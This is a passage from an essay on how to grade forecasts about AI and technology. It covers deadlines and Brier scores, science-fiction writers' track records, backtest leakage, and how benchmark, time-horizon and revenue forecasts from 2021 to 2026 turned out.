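They say their misses had more to do with timing than with direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to export controls. Their 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model also came true after its deadline. They still defend strict deadlines, because a prediction with no deadline can never fail. *Futurism's Track Record* reports that, over a longer history, futurists were also far better at judging what would become feasible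 than when.

Judging forecasts by a single deadline can favor the worse forecaster, though. The table shows three invented forecasts of when AI will pass some test, graded after it passes in 2026.

| Forecaster | By end of 2025 | By end of 2026 | By end of 2027 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected it soon | 90% | 95% | 98% | 0.27 |
| Unsure | 50% | 75% | 90% | 0.11 |
| Expected it much later | 5% | 10% | 20% | 0.48 |

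If only the 2025 deadline were graded, the person who expected a long wait would score far better than the one who was a year too early. Grading all three dates still penalises the early forecast, but doesn't treat it as worse than the late one.

Another mistake is to grade the most likely date as if it were the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029. If AGI then arrives in 2029, critics may say the forecast was two years too early, even though AGI arrived in the median year. "AI 2027" is easy to misjudge in this way because Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

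A detailed scenario is also unlikely to come true in full, even if the forecaster considers every step probable. If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%. So eight correct steps out of ten is as good a result as the forecaster should have expected.

### Grading science-fiction writers

Only people who wrote decades ago have long track records of forecasting decades ahead. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky wanted predictors who weren't famous for having been right, so he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of science fiction, and asked Arb Research to grade the predictions in their nonfiction.

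Arb searched about a third of it and graded hundreds of predictions, including on how far each went beyond what people already believed. The table covers those made at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky leaves out the ambiguous cases and near misses, and the next column counts them as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving those out | Share right, counting them as wrong | Difficult predictions, leaving those out |
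|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Karnofsky considers the record fine overall, with Asimov's impressive, Clarke's solid, and Heinlein's bad. He admits he had no clear standard for how many correct predictions a reasonable person should make, so he judged partly by how surprising the successful ones seemed. In 1964, for example, Asimov foresaw that people would study documents and read books on the screens of their phones. In the same set of predictions, he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

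Readers can reach opposite verdicts on the same list of forecasts. NPR and Business Insider praised Asimov's 1964 forecasts as "right on" and "spot on", while VICE called his vision as a whole wildly off. Individual grades can also be disputed. A reader of Karnofsky's post noted that the graders had marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. People reached orbit in 1961, so the grade depends on what Heinlein meant by space travel.

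Strict grading makes an even larger difference for Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who predicts accelerating technological progress. An audit of his 1999 predictions for 2009 found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. In a follow-up on his predictions for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky calls this record somewhere between mediocre and fine. A stricter grader, who took 59 of Kurzweil's predictions exactly as written, accepted only four, or 7%. In one of the rejected predictions, Kurzweil said that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Book-sized computers existed, but the grader required all four sizes.

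The strict grader also objected to how the 2019 audit combined its volunteers' votes. Of all the votes, 12% were "true", but after the audit averaged the votes on each prediction, only 3 of 105 predictions came out as true. Averaging moves every disputed prediction towards the middle, so it also cut the share that were plainly false, from 52% to about 30%.

These hit rates don't measure how confident the forecasters were, which Karnofsky deliberately set aside. A 2002 paper judged about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. If Kahn and Wiener were 90% sure of each forecast, their Brier score would be 0.45, far worse than if they had said 50% every time. If they were 45% sure, it would be about 0.25. Karnofsky thinks many past futurists were overconfident but still had interesting ideas with a reasonable chance of being right,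 and that people who criticize their overconfidence should acknowledge this.

### Questions written after the answer

Forecasters who can't wait even a year for results use backtests. An analyst running a backtest can pick whichever method fits the known outcome, and the questions themselves can give away the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster tested in 2025 on a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the question has already been settled can work out that the answer is no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set had been settled early in this way.

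Information from the future can also leak into the evidence. A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. In finance, many databases show the earnings that the energy company Enron restated in 2002 rather than the figures investors originally saw.

Revised data causes the same problem for AI trends. METR's January 2026 revision made its past trend steeper, so a backtest that "predicts" 2025 from the new figures uses a trend line that nobody could have drawn at the time. The analyst also now knows which benchmarks people still care about.

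These weaknesses may explain some claims that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters. As of May 2026, the best human forecasters on Metaculus still beat individual AI forecasters on questions about the future, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). Most such claims relied on backtests whose results nobody had reliably reproduced in live forecasting.

### The answer, the reasoning or the decision

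The hardest disagreement is over what should be graded. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* argues for grading the final answer, because other people can check it. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that this ignores most of the evidence about someone's judgement. He argued that AI could be dangerous when almost nobody took the idea seriously, and he wasn't trying to build a score on a forecasting site. They have a point about which problem deserved attention, but his early warning isn't evidence that his probabilities are accurate.

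Others would grade the reasoning behind a forecast. In his 1998 book *Futurewise*, the futurist Patrick Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them. He was right that people would back up their data online, but he reasoned that they would do so because floppy disks were too small, when much larger portable disks were already on sale. Grading only the answers would give him credit for the backups and none for the phone lines. His reasoning failed both times, and that should matter to anyone deciding whether to trust his next forecast.

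People who grade the reasoning behind a forecast usually know the outcome already, so they can find something sound in a failed forecast or something foolish in a successful one. Alexander's defence of the structure of Biological Anchors could be suspected of this hindsight bias. But Cotra had published her growth rates, so anyone could compare them with later measurements. When forecasters record their inputs as well as their conclusions, people can grade both with much less hindsight bias.

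A third group cares mainly about decisions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) criticizes AI forecasters for rarely tying their questions to particular choices. For example, one forecasting tournament opened with a question about how many papers on language processing researchers would post online, and it is hard to see who would act differently because of the answer.

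Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $10 million loss if some AI ability arrives. It is worth buying if the probability of that ability arriving is above 10%, so someone who trusted a forecast of 16% would buy it and someone who trusted 8% would not. If the ability then arrives, the first person has spent $1 million and the second loses $10 million. At a price of $3 million neither would buy, and at $500,000 both would. The gap between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts hardly mattered as evidence about their views, but it could matter a great deal to someone whose break-even probability falls between the two forecasts.

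Karnofsky applies a similar standard to long-range forecasts. He argues that predictions of transformative AI should be taken seriously even if they are only about as reliable as Asimov's, because so much would depend on their being right. This may be a good reason to prepare, but a forecaster could meet that standard while being wrong half the time. People with more or less to lose from a wrong forecast would need different standards, and they can each apply their own only if the forecaster publishes a probability along with the advice.

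## How forecasts made in advance have turned out

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest to forecast AI scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best AI then scored 6.9%. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind, who could win money for accuracy, expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), the best score on that day was 50.3%, because Google published a result just in time.

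The same forecasters expected a score of 57% on MMLU, but the actual score was 68%. They slightly underestimated results on a video recognition test and overestimated results only on a test of recognizing deliberately altered images.

MATH was too new for anyone to fit a trend to it, since only a couple of models had published results. The forecasters' predictions were still close to a straight line on the logit scale, rising about 0.7 a year to a little over 50% by June 2025. The actual score rose 2.6 on that scale in the first year. A wide range based on similar cases might have done better. For example, a commenter on Steinhardt's post recalled LAMBADA, an older language test on which scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

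Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, but that doesn't explain the whole error. Steinhardt had also commissioned a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record. The group gave only about a one in four chance that the score would pass 50.3% even by 2026.

A year later, extending the line gave a forecast that was too high instead of too low. If MATH scores had repeated their first-year gain, they would have reached about 93% in June 2023, 24 points above the actual result of 69.6%. Repeating the latest score would have given a forecast 19 points too low. Steinhardt had also made his own forecast by then, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) puts the outcome at its 41st percentile, so he was slightly too high. He had combined past trends with a list of likely improvements, such as larger models and better step-by-step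 reasoning. Most of them happened, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. Thinking about causes helped here, but he made only two forecasts this way, and by his own grading the crowd on Metaculus did slightly better.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. The table shows the average probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved, including the Olympiad gold medal of July 2025.

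| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The AI experts did better, perhaps because they knew more. In their first round of forecasts, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% in 2024. Steinhardt says this was because they didn't anticipate Google's result.

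But experts on climate technology also expected more progress than the superforecasters did, and this made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts may simply expect fast progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when that field is AI. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

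Individual forecasters in the tournament beat neither a rule that predicted no change nor one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. We can't tell from this comparison how the rules did on AI alone, because it includes questions about nuclear weapons and renewable energy, and many of them concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. For MATH, at least, a no-change forecast would have been very inaccurate.

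The tournament's forecasters also underestimated spending on training, one of the causes of AI progress. Their high-end estimate for the most expensive training run of 2025 was about $70 million, while Cotra's Biological Anchors report had assumed $1 billion. GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million, which is almost six times the forecasters' estimate and 40% of Cotra's. Cotra's forecast of spending was much better than her forecast of algorithmic progress.

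The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and the long-run risks they expected, so these results are little help in deciding whose views on human extinction to trust.

### A better year for benchmark forecasts

In late 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast 2025. The 421 participants were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

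| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
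| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters beat a no-change rule on every benchmark, although only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. The starting values in the table include scores from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open and which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. About a third of the participants had already answered by then, so their forecasts deserve more credit than they appear to in the table.

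The worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench. From the reasons participants gave, Epoch AI thinks many of them assumed the test would stay hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about their models' hacking skills. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Participants expected scores to rise quickly towards 90%, as scores on other benchmarks often had.

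A trend line would not have made the revenue forecast accurate. Many participants seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple. The starting figure was also out of date, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, which is slightly better than the median forecast but still more than a third too low, because revenue grew 4.8-fold. But for public concern, the no-change rule was much more accurate than the forecasters.

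Forecasters also predicted, with no trend to extend, whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would, and both rose. The rating for biological and other mass-casualty weapons also rose, though the forecast probability was 30%. Many forecasters doubted that AI could invent a truly new kind of threat, and they seem to have been right. But AI could also reach the higher rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and it did, which they hadn't expected either.

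People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project who shared their results came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did well on Cybench, but their worst results were on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where their forecasts were too high.

### AI 2027 at two thirds of its speed

"AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025, described events month by month, so its writers could later compare it with what happened. Early in 2026 they concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's speed. Counting all 15 measurable predictions equally gives 75% instead, though seven of them concerned computing power.

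The writers judged that most of the scenario's descriptions, such as unreliable personal assistants and much more useful coding agents, were on schedule. They had expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they estimated its actual lead at two months at most.

The "AI 2027" scenario predicted faster progress overall than occurred, but too little revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. In October, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and ranked "AI 2027" among the most accurate. The 65% figure compares reality only with the scenario, so it doesn't show whether plain trend lines through the same 15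 quantities would have been more accurate.

### FrontierMath, and where to start the line

Todd is a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed monthly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first forecasts from its 339 experts. When the best FrontierMath score was 19%, the median expert forecast a score of 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a central forecast of 90% or more. AI reached 94% in September 2026, more than four years before the forecast date.

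Todd reports that he forecast 32% by the end of 2026, but the panel's question asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. He may have interpolated or given the wrong year. If the 32% was for 2025, his error was about nine points instead of more than 60.

A trend line drawn in the summer of 2025 could have been much more or much less accurate than Todd's forecast. The table assumes that the 19% score came eight months after the 2% score from before o3.

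| Forecast made in summer 2025 | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit line through 2% and 19% | 44% | 93% |
| Line in raw percentages through 2% and 19% | 28% | 47% |
| Line starting from OpenAI's 24% for o3 | Below 19% | Below 19% |
| Outcome | 41% | 94% |

The logit line looks very good, but it passes through only two points, and nearly all its slope comes from the announcement of a single model. A line starting a few weeks later, with o3's announced score, would have sloped downwards. There is no record of anyone drawing the successful line at the time.

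Todd gives two reasons for his miss. He did not fully appreciate how fast a score can rise in percentage points when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. He also couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between that trend and the old one, but the faster trend continued.

Newer models passed another limit that had seemed sensible. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled 127 runs by many models and found that together they had solved 57% of the problems. Further runs would probably not have taken the total past 70%. That estimate may well have been correct for the models that existed then, but anyone who used it as the top of an S-curve for future models would have been wrong within about a year.

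The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, look even worse, but the evidence is thinner. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a median expert forecast of 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed in December 2025. The forecasts concern the benchmark's hard section, which had only 15 problems, so 14% means about two problems and 33% means five. A model that solves five out of 15 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The question also counts the best score by any model, which favours lucky runs. Todd gives a score of 53%, or eight problems, for the end of 2025, so the forecasts were almost certainly too low, though it is hard to say by how much.

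### A mathematics problem expected in 2054

In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

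The LEAP panel expected it sooner, but still far too late. In 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Forecasters had no trend line to extend, because a Millennium problem is either solved or unsolved. They had only the human record, in which mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one is 9% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The first two figures almost match the experts' forecasts. Several panellists mentioned the slow historical rate, so some may have reasoned this way. That is a respectable use of past cases, but all those cases were human solutions. The median date of 2054 was more pessimistic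 than the historical rate, at which one would expect the next solution, by anyone, around 2042.

Panellists who gave high probabilities pointed to AI's Olympiad results and rising FrontierMath scores. Several also cited a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might show it within a year and a half. Others replied that known techniques can solve contest problems but not Millennium problems. Todd had also expected a gap of this kind. The people who extended a trend from easier to harder mathematics were right, although they had no formula showing that the link would hold.

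Murphy and colleagues will decide the question based on credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems. Todd notes that nobody has formally validated the Navier–Stokes solution yet, and that doing so could take several years. The forecasts for 2027 could therefore still count as correct on a technicality.

In a related forecast from January 2026, Cotra was about 80% confident that at the end of the year AI would still be unable to write from scratch a paper good enough for a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026), written with five months of the year left, she recalls that after AI proved dozens of specialised theorems, she decided the forecast had clearly failed. When she looked more closely, she found the case more ambiguous.

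### Forecasts of the time horizon

METR's time horizon has a longer record than most benchmarks, so we can test particular trend lines against it. Greenblatt had found plausible a causal argument for a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the eight-hour figure was too high by a factor of 3.5. He had presented it as a possibility, not as his central forecast, but he says he also expected somewhat more progress than he saw. Projecting back from GPT-5's result at his doubling time for 2025 gives a horizon of about 45 minutes in January. Extending that forward at the pace of 2024 gives 1.7 hours for August, and the longer historical trend gives 1.5 hours. Both extrapolations were too low, but only by a factor of about 1.4 or 1.5.

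Greenblatt then forecast a doubling time of around 170 days for the next two years. How well this has done so far depends on which version of METR's tasks is used to set the starting point. Starting from GPT-5's horizon on the version he used, the forecast for November 2026 is about 15 hours. METR's January revision gave GPT-5 a longer horizon, which raises the forecast to 23 hours. In November, METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours on a different set of tasks. Greenblatt's forecast therefore looks much too slow from the first starting point but quite good from the second, and we can't tell which comparison is right without running GPT-5 on the newest tasks.

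In March, Cotra withdrew her forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 as much too low. She noted that METR's set contained 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run), work that would take people weeks or months. With ten months left, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. She guessed more than 100 hours instead, if anyone could still measure it.

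With less than four weeks of the year left, METR's figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast and well inside her original range of 15 to 40. Simple extrapolations available in January, starting from five hours, gave 18 hours after a year using METR's whole record, 34 using the trend since 2023, and 86 using the trend since 2024. Her adjusted forecast was closer than any of them. The March revision looks like an overreaction to one very noisy measurement.

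That verdict could be unfair to her second forecast, which she made with tasks like METR's old ones in mind. The new tasks are harder, so the same agents might have a much longer horizon on the old kind. Her doubts about measurement were justified. She also questioned whether horizons of many weeks mean much. People can usually split long projects into shorter pieces, she argued, so an agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size.

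The LEAP panel forecast the 80% horizon in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The medians for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours, up from a starting value of 1.5 hours. All were below METR's slowest trend line, which has a doubling time of 196 days and gives 3.7 hours. Doubling times of 131 and 89 days give 5.8 and 10.9 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Todd says AI passed the three-hour mark in April, when Anthropic announced the model.

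Any of the three lines would probably have been more accurate than the panel, but it is still unclear which would have been closest. Todd had forecast six hours and thought in October that he was on track, but METR's figure of 27 hours is for 50% success, so it doesn't settle the question.

### Company leaders

Murphy and colleagues collected dated predictions by the heads of AI companies. In December 2024 Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. When that date came, the leading system still failed about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, so his deadline is still a year away. In August 2025 his colleague Jack Clark still expected developers to be able to build such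 a system by the end of 2026, according to *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, who are not AI sceptics, now expect even a superhuman AI researcher only in 2027.

Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it came from looking back over the results. The leaders didn't specify a measure for most of their claims, so nobody can say what a trend line would have predicted in those cases.

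The panel's contrasting view is also hard to grade. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, the scenario closest to the leaders' claims. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that experts were instead asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still answer 23%, expecting some colleagues to disagree.

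By spring 2026, after several of these misses, the panel had changed its forecasts only slightly. On a ten-level scale of AI's impact by 2040, experts' forecasts had risen by 0.2 levels since the previous summer and superforecasters' by 0.4. The median expert now gave an 80% chance that AI would outperform leading professionals in all desk work before 2100 and, if that happened, expected it in 2050.

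### Money, jobs and growth

AI companies' revenue continued to exceed forecasts in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by December, but Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July. Extrapolating from 2025's 4.8-fold growth would have come closer, with revenue passing $100 billion in October, though that calculation starts from a $30.4 billion total that includes xAI. Todd's own median forecast for December, $225 billion, may be too high.

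Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. A no-change rule would have given the same forecast. Their success is less impressive than it sounds, because hardly anyone expected large effects this early, but it is evidence against the idea that people underestimated everything about AI.

Most panellists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The survey had shown them a starting value of 2%, which researchers later revised to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. That range is too wide to tell whether the panellists underestimated the growth or started from the wrong number.

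One of the panel's forecasts can be compared directly with a linear extrapolation. Murphy and colleagues report that white-collar employment in the United States would grow by 6.8% between January 2025 and December 2030 if its recent linear trend continued. The median expert expected 2%. Employment data for December 2030 will show which forecast was closer, but not how much of any shortfall AI caused.
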